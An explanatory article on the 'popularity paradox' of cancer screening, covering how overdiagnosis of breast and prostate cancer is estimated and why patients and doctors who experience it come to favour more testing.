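# The popularity paradox of screening: why overdiagnosis wins support for the test that caused it

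## What the popularity paradox is

The popularity paradox is that a medical screening programme can gain supporters by treating more people needlessly. Screening means testing people without symptoms to find disease early. Some of the disease it finds is real but would never have caused any trouble. The people who have it usually undergo treatment, do well and credit the test. Most of the writing on the paradox concerns cancer, especially prostate and breast cancer.

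An invented but ordinary patient, a man of 63, feels well and has a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that both healthy and cancerous prostate tissue produce. His level is high. A biopsy, in which a doctor takes small samples of tissue, shows cancer, and a surgeon removes the prostate. Ten years later the man is alive and free of cancer. The operation left him with some incontinence, but he thinks it was worth it, and he tells his friends that the test saved his life.

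He may be right. The cancer might have spread and killed him if nobody had found it early. But it might instead have caused symptoms a few years later, when treatment would still have cured him, in which case the test did little more than bring the operation forward. Or it might have caused no symptoms before he died of a stroke at 85. In all three cases he would have had the same high reading, the same confirmed cancer and the same ten good years. Nobody can now tell which case was his, because the surgeon removed the cancer before anyone could see how it would develop.

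If the last history is the true one, the man was overdiagnosed, meaning that he was diagnosed with a real abnormality that would never have caused symptoms or death in his lifetime. *Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) describes two ways this happens. Some cancers never progress, or even shrink, and others grow so slowly that the patient dies of another cause first. The second way depends on the patient as well as the tumour, so even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed if doctors find it when it is very small, or in somebody with few years left.

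Overtreatment is treatment that cannot help the patient, and it includes all treatment of an overdiagnosed condition. In the last history, the man's operation was overtreatment. If his doctors had only monitored the cancer, he would have been overdiagnosed but not overtreated. Overtreatment also happens without screening. *Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine* (Brodersen, Kramer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a child with earache and no fever who receives antibiotics. A doctor can recognise the mistake in that individual child because good evidence shows what such children need. The prostate patient's doctors could not recognise the mistake in his case, because they followed the accepted criteria for cancer and his tissue sample met them.

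A false positive is different from overdiagnosis. Suppose the man's neighbour has the same high PSA reading, but his biopsy and later tests show no cancer. He goes through some anxious weeks and an unpleasant procedure, then learns that the alarm was false. The overdiagnosed man never learns that he was overdiagnosed. Welch and Black judge that the effects of a false positive are mostly temporary, while those of overdiagnosis can last for life.

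### Where the name comes from

Angela Raffle and Muir Gray, two British specialists in screening, stated the paradox in their textbook *Screening: Evidence and Practice* (2007). They wrote that as the harm from overdiagnosis and overtreatment grows, so does the number of people "who believe they owe their health, or even their life, to the programme". The cancer epidemiologist Anthony Miller quoted this in his review of the book for the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*. Miller (2008) considered PSA testing the clearest case. No randomised trial had then shown unequivocally that the test reduced deaths from prostate cancer, yet many men whose cancers it had found believed it had saved them, as did their relatives and urologists. These men tended to join the groups that campaigned for testing. People who pointed out the lack of evidence, including Miller, met great hostility, and he thought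 the conflict might be impossible to resolve.

A second edition of the textbook followed in 2019, with Anne Mackie as third author. Raffle introduced it in PHE Screening's *New version of Screening* (2019), a post on the English screening programmes' blog. She wrote that concepts hardly in common use when the first edition came out had since become mainstream. One change she noted was a general acceptance that programmes must measure and acknowledge their harms as well as their benefits.

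In the United States, H. Gilbert Welch, a physician, and William Black, a radiologist, had worked on overdiagnosis before the paradox was named. Dartmouth Medicine's *Hunting too hard* credits Black with first interesting Welch in cancer screening. It also describes how Welch used the rise in American prostate cancer diagnoses, from about 100,000 in 1975 to about 220,000 in 2003, to argue that much of the disease being detected was harmless. In their 2010 review, Welch and Black cited Raffle and Gray on the paradox and extended it. They argued that more and more people know a friend, a relative or a celebrity who "owes their life" to early detection, and that this makes screening more popular. Welch later told an interviewer that more overdiagnosis makes screening more popular (Nogueira, 2020), and he repeated the point in an essay, *You can't test your way to health*.

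The short version of the paradox claims more than the original. Raffle and Gray's claim was about the number of people who believe screening helped them, and their result follows almost by arithmetic once overdiagnosed patients credit the test. Whether those people then make screening more popular with everyone else depends on how people influence one another, and that needs separate evidence.

Other authors use the name more loosely. Brodersen and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ*, describe patients who seem cured of a disease that needed no cure, but they use "popularity paradox" for a different step, in which overdiagnosis inflates incidence (the rate of new diagnoses) and the apparent rise makes people feel more at risk and strengthens the case for screening. Vos and Westgeest (2025), in *Less is more*, summarise a Dutch advisory council's report in which the term means that screening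 produces more diagnoses, therefore looks more valuable, and so leads to more screening. An article in UnHerd about the former British prime minister David Cameron's prostate cancer applies the term to people with abnormal results who urge others to have the test.

These mechanisms may operate together, but they are different. A man who reads that prostate cancer is on the rise may ask for a test without having met a survivor, and without anyone being grateful for screening. Raffle and Gray's narrower sense seems the one worth keeping, because it isolates the odd part, that people harmed by a programme go on to vouch for it.

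### Two invented programmes

The number of people who believe a test saved them can far exceed the number it did save. Suppose programmes A and B each save 10 lives, but A overdiagnoses 10 people and B overdiagnoses 100. If everyone who was saved or overdiagnosed credits the test, A has 20 believers, of whom 10 (50%) are right, and B has 110, of whom 10 (about 9%) are right. B has done ten times as much harm through overdiagnosis for no extra benefit, yet it has more than five times as many people ready to speak up for it.

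If screening saves S people and overdiagnoses O, then S + O people believe it saved their lives, and the share who are right is S / (S + O). More overdiagnosis therefore increases the number of believers but lowers the share who are right.

The assumption that everyone credits the test is too strong, but B can have more believers than A without it. If only one overdiagnosed person in ten credited the test, A would have 11 believers and B would have 20. B stays ahead as long as some overdiagnosed people credit the test and do so at the same rate in both programmes.

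The number of grateful patients does not show which kind of programme they came from, so popularity is not a sign of harm. A third programme that saved 110 people and overdiagnosed nobody would also have 110 believers, and their testimony would sound the same as the testimony from B.

For real programmes, published estimates give only a rough idea of how many women who credit the test with saving them are right. Welch and Black drew up a draft balance sheet for a thousand women who have a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every year for ten years from the age of 50. One woman avoids a death from breast cancer, and between two and ten are overdiagnosed and treated needlessly. If all of these women credited the test, between one in three and one in eleven would be right. Another five to fifteen women learn of their cancer earlier with no effect on their prognosis. Those who do well have just as much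 reason to feel saved. If all five to fifteen also credited the test, the share who were right would fall to between one in eight and one in 26, but some of them will die of the disease and are unlikely to credit it.

These numbers come from two prominent critics of overdiagnosis, and the wide ranges show how uncertain they are. A related analysis by Welch and a colleague, Frankel, shows how much the results depend on the assumed benefit of screening. According to the Los Angeles Times (2011), they put the chance that a screening mammogram had saved the life of a 50-year-old woman with breast cancer at 3% if screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 5%, and at 17% if it cuts them by 25%. Even at age 70, when the chance was highest, screening had saved fewer than a quarter of the women whose cancers it caught.

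### The loop

So far this is only a miscount. It becomes a loop if the miscount leads to more screening, which Welch and Black describe as a cycle of positive feedback, meaning that the result of a process drives more of the same process. The loop has five steps:

1. A screening test detects abnormalities in people who feel well, and some of these would never have caused harm.
2. Doctors cannot tell which ones are harmless, so they treat nearly all of them.
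3. The patients with harmless abnormalities do well, as they would have done anyway, and are grateful to the test.
4. The same patients enter the statistics as successes, so that figures such as the share of patients alive after five years improve even if no fewer people die of the disease.
5. Grateful patients and better-looking figures persuade more people to have the test, and persuade doctors and policymakers to offer it more widely, which returns the loop to the first step with more people in it.

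Nobody in this sequence has to be dishonest or careless. The patient is sincere, and the doctor has followed the guidelines and seen a good result. The physician David Ransohoff has analysed this pattern of reward for prostate screening. Companies with a financial interest can also promote screening. Raghavan (2026), in *Prostate Screening Saved My Life*, notes that a pharmaceutical company with an interest in prostate cancer treatments paid for a Super Bowl advertisement in which a patient announced that PSA screening had saved his life. But what patients and doctors honestly observe could sustain the loop without any advertising.

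Some of the steps are more certain than others. The first two follow from the biology of slow-growing disease and the limits of prognosis, and the fourth is arithmetic. The third and fifth are claims about what people feel and how institutions respond, so they could hold strongly in one country or for one cancer and weakly elsewhere.

The name is easily confused with the prevention paradox, described by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. He observed that a preventive measure can bring a large benefit to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. The popularity paradox instead concerns a harm that individuals mistake for a benefit.

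### Why it does not make screening useless

Programme B causes overdiagnosis but still saves ten lives. The paradox is about what gratitude can prove, and it doesn't settle whether a given programme does more good than harm. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, point out that overdiagnosis occurs even in screening of proven efficacy. Welch and Black accept that in both breast and prostate cancer it may coexist with a real reduction in deaths. They find little sign that screening for cervical and colorectal cancer leads to cancer overdiagnosis, since the rate of new diagnoses has been falling; any overdiagnosis there mostly concerns precursors of cancer, such as bowel polyps. Welch, who has argued against overdiagnosis more forcefully than most, wrote in a lecture handout, *Overdiagnosis*, that he was not telling people never to be screened for cancer.

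PSA testing, the standard example of the paradox, shows that the two questions can have different answers. In 2008, Miller could fairly write that the trials had not settled whether it prevented any deaths from prostate cancer. Quest's *Twenty-Three-Year Follow-Up on European Randomized Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* has since summarised a large trial in which screening reduced deaths from the disease by 13%, preventing one death for every 456 men invited. So some of the men who say the test saved them are right, and the same trial found that screening increased the number of diagnoses.

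People still disagree about what to make of this. Raghavan objects that the trial showed no gain in overall survival, and that many men in advocacy groups have had "curative" treatment for a condition unlikely to threaten their lives. A group of patient advocates replied to him in The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Screening Controversies*. They agreed that nobody should casually claim that PSA screening saved their life, but rejected his suggestion that screening has no meaningful clinical value and resented being treated as people who repeat what clinicians and industry tell them. Andrew Vickers, a researcher quoted in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *The Truth About PSA Tests and Prostate Cancer Screening*, says that whether PSA screening does more good than harm "depends on how it is performed".

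## Why overdiagnosis can be estimated in a population but not seen in a patient

The man whose surgeon removed his prostate at 63 had three possible histories, and in all of them he was well ten years later. Other patients have a worse one, in which the test finds the cancer early, doctors treat it, and it kills the patient anyway. With that history added, everyone whose disease doctors find by screening and then treat belongs to one of four groups:

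1. Saved: early treatment prevented a death that later treatment would not have prevented.
2. Cured either way: the disease would have caused symptoms later, and treatment would still have worked then.
3. Died either way: the disease was fatal despite early treatment.
4. Overdiagnosed: the disease would never have caused symptoms or death.

A patient who is alive and disease-free many years later is very unlikely to be one of those who die either way, but she could belong to any of the other groups.

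*What is the point* (Keen and Keen, 2009) roughly estimates the sizes of the groups for breast cancer. It considers 1,000 women who develop the disease in the 15 years after turning 50. Without screening, 173 would die of it in that time and 827 would not. The 827 include both the women cured either way and the overdiagnosed, and the calculation does not separate them. If repeated mammograms cut deaths by 20%, screening saves 35 of the 173 and the other 138 still die. So 862 of the women survive, 35 of them (4%) because of the test.

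These groups simplify the disease. Keen and Keen concede that the trials cannot show whether screening cures a few women or delays death a little in many. Early detection may also spare some women harsher treatment, so a woman who would have been cured with or without screening could still benefit from it.

### What would reveal a case

According to Bulliard and Chiolero, a case is overdiagnosis if and only if the patient dies of something else before the detected disease causes symptoms. To observe this, doctors would have to leave the disease untreated and wait until the patient either developed symptoms, which would rule out overdiagnosis, or first died of something else, such as a stroke, which would confirm it. Until then, the question would stay open, perhaps for decades.

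Treatment prevents doctors from seeing how a tumour would have developed, as it did with the man of 63. If he dies of a stroke at 85 with no sign of cancer, no one can tell whether the tumour was harmless or the operation cured him. A pathologist can describe the tumour as it was on the day of the operation but not what it would have become. Doctors can rarely leave a detected cancer untreated just to see what happens, because doing so is often unethical.

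Sometimes a whole category of disease has this problem. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts of the breast. The US National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Screening (PDQ®)*, a summary for health professionals, reports 4,900 diagnoses in the United States in 1983, before mammography was common, and about 59,000 expected in 2025. Doctors treat nearly every case, so the course of DCIS without treatment is poorly understood. Women treated for DCIS die of breast cancer less often than other women of their age. That could mean that the condition is mostly harmless, that treatment works, or that women who attend screening are healthier to begin with.

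A tumour's features do affect how likely it is to be overdiagnosed. In *The benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* (2013), an independent UK panel (Marmot, Altman and colleagues) expected overdiagnosed cancers to be smaller and slower-growing than others, and more often DCIS. An Australian cohort study, *Survival Benefits and Less Intensive Treatment for Women with Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, classed 180 of 560 screen-detected cancers (32%) as potential overdiagnosis, 137 of them in situ. But these features cannot confirm that a particular cancer was overdiagnosed. The UK panel noted that when surgeons remove screen-detected DCIS by local excision alone, 10% of the women develop invasive breast cancer within ten years.

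People who disagree about much else in screening agree that doctors cannot tell which patients have been overdiagnosed. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, states that it is never possible to tell directly which cancers are overdiagnosed. Frederic Grannis, a thoracic surgeon who thinks critics have greatly exaggerated overdiagnosis, also accepts that doctors cannot at present identify the cancers that will regress or stay dormant (*The myth of cancer overdiagnosis*, 2026).

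### Counting the excess

Overdiagnosis can't be seen in a single patient, but it may still show up as a difference between two large groups. Researchers estimate it by measuring excess incidence, which is the number of diagnoses in a screened population beyond those expected without screening, after allowing for earlier detection. A randomised trial gives the cleanest comparison because random assignment makes the groups alike.

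Suppose researchers invite one group of women for mammograms over several years and do not invite a control group. The invited group will soon have more diagnoses, but many of these are cancers that screening has found earlier. The same kinds of cancer are growing in the control group, and doctors will diagnose them when a lump appears. The lead time is the interval between detection by screening and the date when symptoms would have led to a diagnosis.

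The researchers therefore stop screening and keep counting new diagnoses in both groups. The invited group should now have fewer than the control group, because screening has already found some of the cancers that would otherwise be diagnosed in this period. If every extra diagnosis was of a cancer that would have been found later anyway, the two groups' totals will eventually be equal. Any excess that remains in the invited group after the lead time has passed is an estimate of overdiagnosis.

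The UK panel analysed a trial in the Swedish city of Malmö. During the screening period, doctors diagnosed 741 breast cancers in the invited group and 591 in the control group, a difference of 150. Over the next 11 years they diagnosed 579 and 614, so the control group caught up by 35. The totals were then 1,320 and 1,205, an excess of 115 rather than the 150 counted when screening ended. The trial therefore gives an estimate that about 115 of the 1,320 cancers were overdiagnosed, but no way to tell which ones.

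Researchers must then choose what to divide the excess by. The panel preferred to use the women who joined the Malmö trial at 55 to 69, because the trial offered screening to the younger control women at the end, which makes the comparison less clear. Among the women aged 55 to 69 at entry, the excess was 82 cancers.

| The 82 extra cancers as a share of | Cancers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| all cancers in the control group, whole follow-up | 698 | 11.7% |
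| all cancers in the invited group, whole follow-up | 780 | 10.5% |
| cancers in the invited group during the screening years | 438 | 18.7% |
| cancers found at a screening visit | 282 | 29.1% |

The same 82 cancers can correctly be described as "about a tenth" or "nearly a third", depending on which total they are divided by. A public health official might reasonably want the share of all cancers over the whole follow-up. A woman deciding whether to accept an invitation would do better with the share during the screening years, which also counts the cancers that are found between mammograms. Much of the published disagreement comes from using different denominators, and it disappears once people state which one they used.

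The estimate also depends on the length of follow-up. If researchers stop too soon, cancers that screening merely found earlier still look like overdiagnosis. If they continue for decades, new cancers unrelated to screening accumulate in both groups, so the same excess becomes a smaller percentage of the total.

### The UK panel and Duffy

The panel, chaired by the epidemiologist Sir Michael Marmot, relied only on trials that had not systematically screened their control groups at the end to estimate overdiagnosis. The data came from the older women in the Malmö trial and from two Canadian trials. The pooled results suggested that about 19% of the cancers diagnosed in invited women during the screening years were overdiagnosed. The panel used a wider set of 11 trials to estimate that screening reduced breast cancer mortality by 20%.

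The panel then applied both figures to 10,000 British women invited to screening every three years for 20 years from age 50. Doctors would diagnose 681 cancers, 129 of them overdiagnosed, and screening would prevent 43 deaths. That is about three overdiagnosed women for each death prevented. The panel concluded that the programme should continue.

Marmot and colleagues warned that these figures give "a spurious impression of accuracy". The three trials together recorded only about 1,200 cancers during their screening years. About a quarter of the control women had mammograms anyway, which would make the estimate too low. The Canadian researchers published their counts only about six years after screening ended, which could make the estimate too high if some lead times are longer than that. All three trials also screened women for much less than the British programme's 20 years.

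Two years before the panel reported, Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening in London, and his colleagues estimated that breast screening prevents two deaths for every woman it overdiagnoses (Queen Mary University of London, *Twice as many lives saved than overdiagnosed by breast screening*). Their estimate of overdiagnoses per life saved was a sixth of the panel's. They used data from the English programme, including a prediction of how many women would have died without it, and from a Swedish trial of 80,000 women.

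The panel distrusted both kinds of evidence. By its account, every Swedish trial except Malmö had offered screening to the control group at the end. If researchers count the cancers found in that final round, they are no longer comparing screening with no screening, but if they exclude those cancers, the control group has had no time to catch up in diagnoses. The estimate of overdiagnosis for the Stockholm trial ranges from minus 2.6% to 39%, depending on whether researchers count them.

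Projections from national trends were no more reliable. The panel asked Cancer Research UK to recalculate overdiagnosis in England under a range of assumptions from published work, including papers by Duffy and two of his critics. The estimates ranged from zero to 36% of invasive cancers diagnosed during the screening years. Duffy's methods could have produced quite different answers under assumptions that were no less reasonable, though this doesn't show that he was wrong.

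### Estimates since 2022

More recent estimates are mostly lower than the panel's, though not all are as low as Duffy's. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* summarises an American study by Ryser and colleagues (2022), who fitted a statistical model to the records of 36,000 women, 718 of whom had a cancer diagnosis. They estimated that with screening every two years between the ages of 50 and 74, 15% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed. A third of these would never have progressed, and the rest were progressing, but the woman would have died of something else before her cancer caused symptoms.

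*A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) compared 57,493 women in England who had breast cancer with 105,653 who did not. In the year after a mammogram, a woman's odds of a diagnosis were 2.3 times those of a woman who had never attended screening. In the second year they were 0.4 times as high, and in the third about half as high. The odds returned to the never-screened level after roughly seven years.

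More than nine years after their last mammogram, women's odds of diagnosis were 5% higher than those of women who had never been screened. Screening could hardly cause extra diagnoses so late, so the researchers concluded that women who attend screening have a slightly higher risk to begin with, and divided all their odds by 1.05. This small correction cut the estimate of overdiagnosis from 9.5% of screen-detected cancers to 3.7%.

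The correction mattered so much because overdiagnosis is a small difference between two large numbers. After the correction, Blyuss and colleagues estimated about 9,700 cancers by age 77 per 100,000 women who attend every screening, against about 9,440 per 100,000 who never attend. A small percentage error in either total can therefore double the difference or eliminate it. The 5% was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% below the never-screened level to 11% above it. The interval around the final 3.7% is 0.8% to 17.4%.

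On a common scale, the panel's estimate is about 13 overdiagnosed women per 1,000 invited, and that of Blyuss and colleagues is just under two. Combining the newer overdiagnosis estimate with the panel's estimate of deaths prevented gives more than two deaths prevented for each overdiagnosed woman. This is close to the older ratio from Duffy, who also worked on the newer study. Using the upper end of the newer study's confidence interval instead gives two overdiagnosed women for each death prevented, fairly close to the panel's three.

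The latest contribution appeared in September 2026. HealthDay's *Less Overdiagnosis In Breast Cancer Screening Than Thought, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Sisse Helle Njor and colleagues re-examined the eight main randomised trials and found them consistent with overdiagnosis below 5%. They compared the trials with Denmark, where some regions began screening as much as 17 years before others. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Reassess a Major Risk of Breast Cancer Screening*, they matched the trials to the Danish data at equal times after screening began, allowing for any screening of the control groups. The excess in the trials was about what would be expected at the same point in the Danish programme, where eventual overdiagnosis is thought to be under 5%.

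This is a good argument against treating an unfinished trial's results as final, but it depends heavily on the Danish benchmark. An earlier Danish study by Jørgensen and colleagues compared screened with unscreened regions and estimated overdiagnosis there at 33%. The UK panel criticised that study because it could not show how much the excess would shrink with longer follow-up, and Njor makes the same point. Still, the trials support a low figure only to the extent that the low Danish figure is right.

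Some of the remaining spread in the estimates comes from real differences between the women studied. American women in the Ryser study had mammograms more often than English women and up to a later age, and an older woman is more likely to die of something else before a cancer causes symptoms. The rest comes from how each method separates early diagnoses from unnecessary ones. The National Cancer Institute still estimates that 20% to 50% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed, citing work from 2010 and 2012. Newer work makes the top of that range hard to defend. A figure between 4% and 15% looks more likely, though the low end depends on uncertain corrections.

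### What defenders of screening object to

Much of the defenders' anger concerns high American estimates. In 2012 Archie Bleyer and Welch compared three decades of American breast cancer diagnoses with the number expected without screening. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, a later review by critics of mammography, uses 31% as its best estimate, based on long-running American data. This amounts to 15 overdiagnosed women per 1,000 invited over 20 years.

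In AuntMinnie's *Mammography's alleged harms*, the radiologists László Tabár and Peter Dean objected mainly that Bleyer and Welch did not know which women had had a mammogram, or whether screening had found any particular cancer. They wrote that Bleyer and Welch had filled the gaps with assumptions built on other assumptions, a method that could produce virtually any desired result. Trials with records on every woman, by contrast, had shown 25% to 30% fewer breast cancer deaths among women invited to screening, and 43% to 49% fewer among those who attended regularly.

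Critics are right that estimates drawn from trends depend on their assumptions, and the UK panel's own exercise gave a range from nothing to 36%. But this weakens low estimates as much as high ones, and it doesn't affect the panel's 19%, which came from randomised trials. Individual records don't solve the problem, because they can show that a mammogram found a woman's cancer but not what the cancer would have done if it hadn't been found. Comparing women who attend screening with women who don't is also unreliable, because the two groups differ in health and wealth. The panel thought this probably explained why such comparisons show a larger benefit from screening than the trials do.

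Some overdiagnosis has to occur, because some women whose cancer is found by a mammogram will die of other causes before it would have caused symptoms. The radiologist Daniel Kopans has nonetheless called overdiagnosis "a myth", invented by people who do not care for breast cancer patients. Grannis opens his article with that remark but ends by calling overdiagnosis a real risk.

His own, more careful argument is that a rise in diagnoses doesn't prove overdiagnosis, because screening brings diagnoses forward. Incidence should rise when a programme starts, and deaths should fall if early treatment works. He adds that Welch and others once suggested that up to 80% of lung cancers found by CT scanning might be overdiagnosed. By his account, a large trial later found only 1% more lung cancers in the scanned group.

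Early estimates have been too high at times. But lead time explains only a temporary rise in diagnoses, and in Malmö the control group had made up only 35 of the 150 extra diagnoses after 11 years. The fall in deaths is also weak evidence about breast screening in particular, because the UK panel judged that better treatment had probably contributed more.

### How often "the test saved my life" is true

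An estimate of overdiagnosis does not tell a woman how likely it is that the test saved her. Keen and Keen calculated that separately. They took the risk of dying of breast cancer without screening, multiplied it by the proportion of those deaths that screening prevents, and divided by the chance of having a cancer that screening can detect:

share saved = (death risk without screening × relative reduction in deaths) ÷ detection rate

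The death risk without screening is hard to measure because most American women now have mammograms. Keen and Keen started with the death risk around 1980, before screening was common, and subtracted the part of the later improvement that an earlier modelling study had credited to better treatment. For women aged 60, this gives 11.8 deaths per 1,000 over 15 years. Over the same period, 64.4 per 1,000 develop breast cancer, and if mammography can detect 80% of these cancers, 51.5 per 1,000 have a detectable one. If screening reduces deaths by 20%, it saves the lives of 11.8 × 0.20 ÷ 51.5, or 4.6%, of the women whose cancer it can detect, which is about one in 22.

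The result changes little with age, from 3.7% at 40 to 4.8% at 65. It is low mainly because most women with breast cancer do not die of it, with or without screening. Even if all these cancers were fatal without screening, a test that prevents 20% of deaths could save at most 20% of the patients.

Welch and Frankel's *Likelihood That a Woman With Screen-Detected Breast Cancer* (2011) started from current death rates instead. Among 100,000 women aged 50, 990 die of breast cancer within 20 years. If mammography has already cut deaths by 20%, there would have been 990 ÷ 0.8, or about 1,240, without it, so screening prevents 250. Over ten years, 2,990 of the women develop breast cancer, and mammography finds 64% of these cases, or 1,910. Screening therefore saves 250 ÷ 1,910, or 13%, of the women whose cancer it finds. The same calculation with reductions of 25% and 5% gives the 17% and 3% mentioned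 earlier.

For the same age and the same 20% reduction, one method therefore gives three times the answer of the other.

| Age 50, 20% fewer deaths | Keen and Keen | Welch and Frankel |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 women | 1.8 (over 15 years) | 2.5 (over 20 years) |
| Screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women | 40.8 (over 15 years) | 19.1 (over 10 years) |
| Share saved | 4.3% | 13% |

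Most of the gap comes from the periods over which they counted. Keen and Keen counted diagnoses and deaths over the same 15 years. If screening finds a woman's cancer in year 14, they count her diagnosis, but if early treatment saves her from dying in year 20, they don't count that as a death prevented. This makes their answer too low. Welch and Frankel counted deaths over 20 years but diagnoses over only ten, so they included some prevented deaths among women diagnosed after year ten without including those women's diagnoses. This makes their answer too high. If a 20% reduction is right, the true share for a 50-year-old probably lies between the two.

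Duffy (2009) made a similar point about timing in *Commentary on 'What is the point'*, when Keen and Keen's paper came out. He compared their result of under 5% with a Swedish trial in which screening prevented 141 deaths among 928 screen-detected cancers, or 15%. He preferred a direct count to a figure combined from different sources. He also objected that the 20% reduction applies to all women invited, including those who don't attend, so the benefit to those who attend must be larger. He suspected, too, that screening prevents a larger share of the deaths that treatment alone cannot prevent.

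These last two objections probably account for only a small part of the gap. The UK panel estimated that screening prevents one death for every 235 women invited or every 180 who attend, and adjusting by that ratio would raise Keen and Keen's 4.3% to about 5.6%. Keen and Keen got 5.3% when they left out the adjustment for better treatment. The Swedish count comes from an old trial, and the National Cancer Institute notes that critics have suspected errors in how causes of death were assigned. Even if Duffy's 15% is right, screening did not save the lives of the other 85% of women whose cancers it found.

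Neither formula contains an estimate of overdiagnosis. Out of the UK panel's 681 cancers, screening prevents 43 deaths (6%) whether 129 of the others are overdiagnosed or only 25. A lower figure for overdiagnosis would move women from the overdiagnosed group to the group who would have been cured with or without screening, and women in both groups have the same reason to think that the test saved them. So that belief would often be mistaken even if the low estimates from Njor and the other defenders are right. Those estimates would change how many of the mistaken women had treatment they never needed, and the popularity paradox in its original sense depends on that number.

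The answer is much more sensitive to how many deaths screening prevents. Welch and Frankel thought readers should use a reduction of 5% to 10%, because the higher values came from trials more than 25 years old. Medical Xpress' *Probability model estimates proportion of women who survive breast cancer* (2011) quotes their conclusion that the true share is now likely to be "well below 10 percent". In their calculation, a 10% reduction gives a share of about 6%. But the UK panel looked at the same trials a year later and judged a 20% reduction the most reasonable figure. It also cited a review of European programmes that found 26% fewer deaths among women invited to screening, which would give a share of about 18%.

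Even the 43% to 49% reduction in deaths that Tabár and Dean report for regular attenders would give a share of only about 39% to 50%. This estimate is generous because it assumes their comparison is free of bias and applies the full reduction to a population in which not everyone attends.

*Earlier breast screening shows mortality benefit*, from AuntMinnie, describes a newer British trial of screening from about age 40, in which deaths fell by 25% in the first ten years, with no significant difference later. The trial's lead author put the lasting benefit at about one life saved per 1,000 women screened. This is close to Keen and Keen's estimate of 1.0 per 1,000 for women starting at 40, which corresponds to a share of 3.7%.

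Better treatment lowers the share of women with screen-detected cancer whom screening saves, even if screening works as well as ever. Suppose new drugs halve the number of women who would die without screening, and screening still prevents a fifth of those deaths. Screening then saves half as many women, because the drugs now cure the others even without early detection. It still finds just as many cancers, so the share saved also halves.

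AgeX, a large randomised trial in England, is testing whether to invite women aged 47 to 73 for screening instead of 50 to 70. The University of Oxford expects to publish the trial's first mortality results in 2027–28 and the final ones in 2032–33. These results will mainly concern women just outside the present age limits, so estimates of the share for a woman in her fifties will still depend largely on the old trials.

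## Why every test result rewards the patient and the doctor

Screening finds cancer in only a small minority of the people tested. Ransohoff, McNaughton Collins and Fowler (2002), in *Why is prostate cancer screening so common*, argued that the others generally do not come away dissatisfied, and that patients with lasting injuries from treatment generally do not turn against the test that led to it. Either reaction would weaken the loop. Ransohoff and colleagues called prostate screening a system without negative feedback, that is, without information showing decision-makers that they were wrong.

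At the time, there was limited evidence that PSA testing did any good and plenty that treatment caused impotence and incontinence, so the test's popularity needed explaining. The three researchers followed an illustrative patient through three decisions: whether to have the test, whether to have aggressive treatment if it found cancer, and how to regard any side effects. They concluded that his experience would make each decision look right to him and his doctor, even if screening and treatment helped nobody.

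### From the result to the side effects

Suppose first that the man's PSA is normal. He is relieved, and grateful to the doctor who suggested the test. The suggestion may have caused some of the worry that the result relieved, but he has no reason to blame anyone for that, and his relief encourages him to have the test again.

Even people who have had a false alarm are usually glad they were tested. The neighbour in the earlier example spent some anxious weeks and had a biopsy for nothing. But when he learns that he doesn't have cancer, he will probably compare that news with the cancer he feared, not with the uneventful month he would have had without the test. A telephone survey of 500 American adults, *Enthusiasm for Cancer Screening in the United States* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2004), fits this account. It found that 87% thought routine cancer screening was almost always a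 good idea, and 38% had had at least one false positive. Of those 38%, more than 40% called the experience very scary or the scariest time of their lives, but 98% were glad they had had the test.

The survey suggests that almost nobody who has a frightening false alarm with no medical benefit regrets the test. It does not show that false alarms make people keener on screening, since most of these people probably had the test because they were already keen. The fear can last, though. *Defining the information needs of lung cancer screening participants* (Ruparel, Quaife and colleagues, 2019) reports on focus groups with 35 current and former smokers in London, where those who had been through false positives in other medical settings still spoke of a "terrible fright".

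If the test finds cancer, the man is grateful for early detection, and he takes a good recovery as confirmation that he and his doctor chose well. Ransohoff and colleagues point out that even a man left impotent and incontinent may attribute his survival to the surgery and be grateful for the cure. He compares his side effects with death and concludes that he has done well. If his cancer was harmless, he should instead compare his life with the same years without the operation, but nothing in his experience prompts him to.

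The researchers thought prostate cancer was an especially revealing case because the harms are fairly common and dramatic, yet people still discount them or explain them away. Patients should find milder side effects even easier to dismiss.

Screening can disappoint people by missing a cancer, or by finding one early that still kills. Some of Ruparel and colleagues' participants worried far more about missed cancers than about false alarms, because further tests can correct a false alarm. One knew of somebody who had received an all-clear by post and was dead six weeks later. A person who hears that story seems more likely to want a better or more frequent test than no test. A family whose father dies of a cancer found by screening may conclude that doctors should have found it sooner. These reactions are guesses, but if they are typical, nearly all the negative feedback on prostate screening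 favours more testing.

### What the doctor hears

A doctor who recommends the test receives these thanks from one patient after another, while a man who stayed well without it has no reason to thank his doctor. Doctors also risk blame mainly for not testing. If a doctor does not offer a PSA test and the man later develops advanced cancer, he can point to the appointment at which she could have ordered one. If she orders the test and he has a needless operation, he may complain about the side effects but not about overdiagnosis, because he doesn't know it happened.

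*Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies from high-income countries, mostly about breast and prostate cancer. Health professionals who preferred to avoid screening found it a considerable mental burden to know that they might miss a chance to save someone. They also feared being blamed for a missed cancer.

Patients complain about doctors who fail to test. In *Patient and Physician Perceptions of Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing Among Black Individuals* (2025), American interviewees described doctors who were reluctant to order a PSA test as dismissive and ignorant of Black patients' risk of prostate cancer. They may well have been right, since Black men's risk is higher than average, but a doctor would hear the same complaint if her refusal were sound. In an online survey of men, *Perspectives and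 Misconceptions of an Online Adult Male Cohort* (2024), 62% said they would be upset if their doctor did not discuss PSA screening with them. A doctor can discuss the test without recommending it, so this figure doesn't show how many men would be upset at not being tested.

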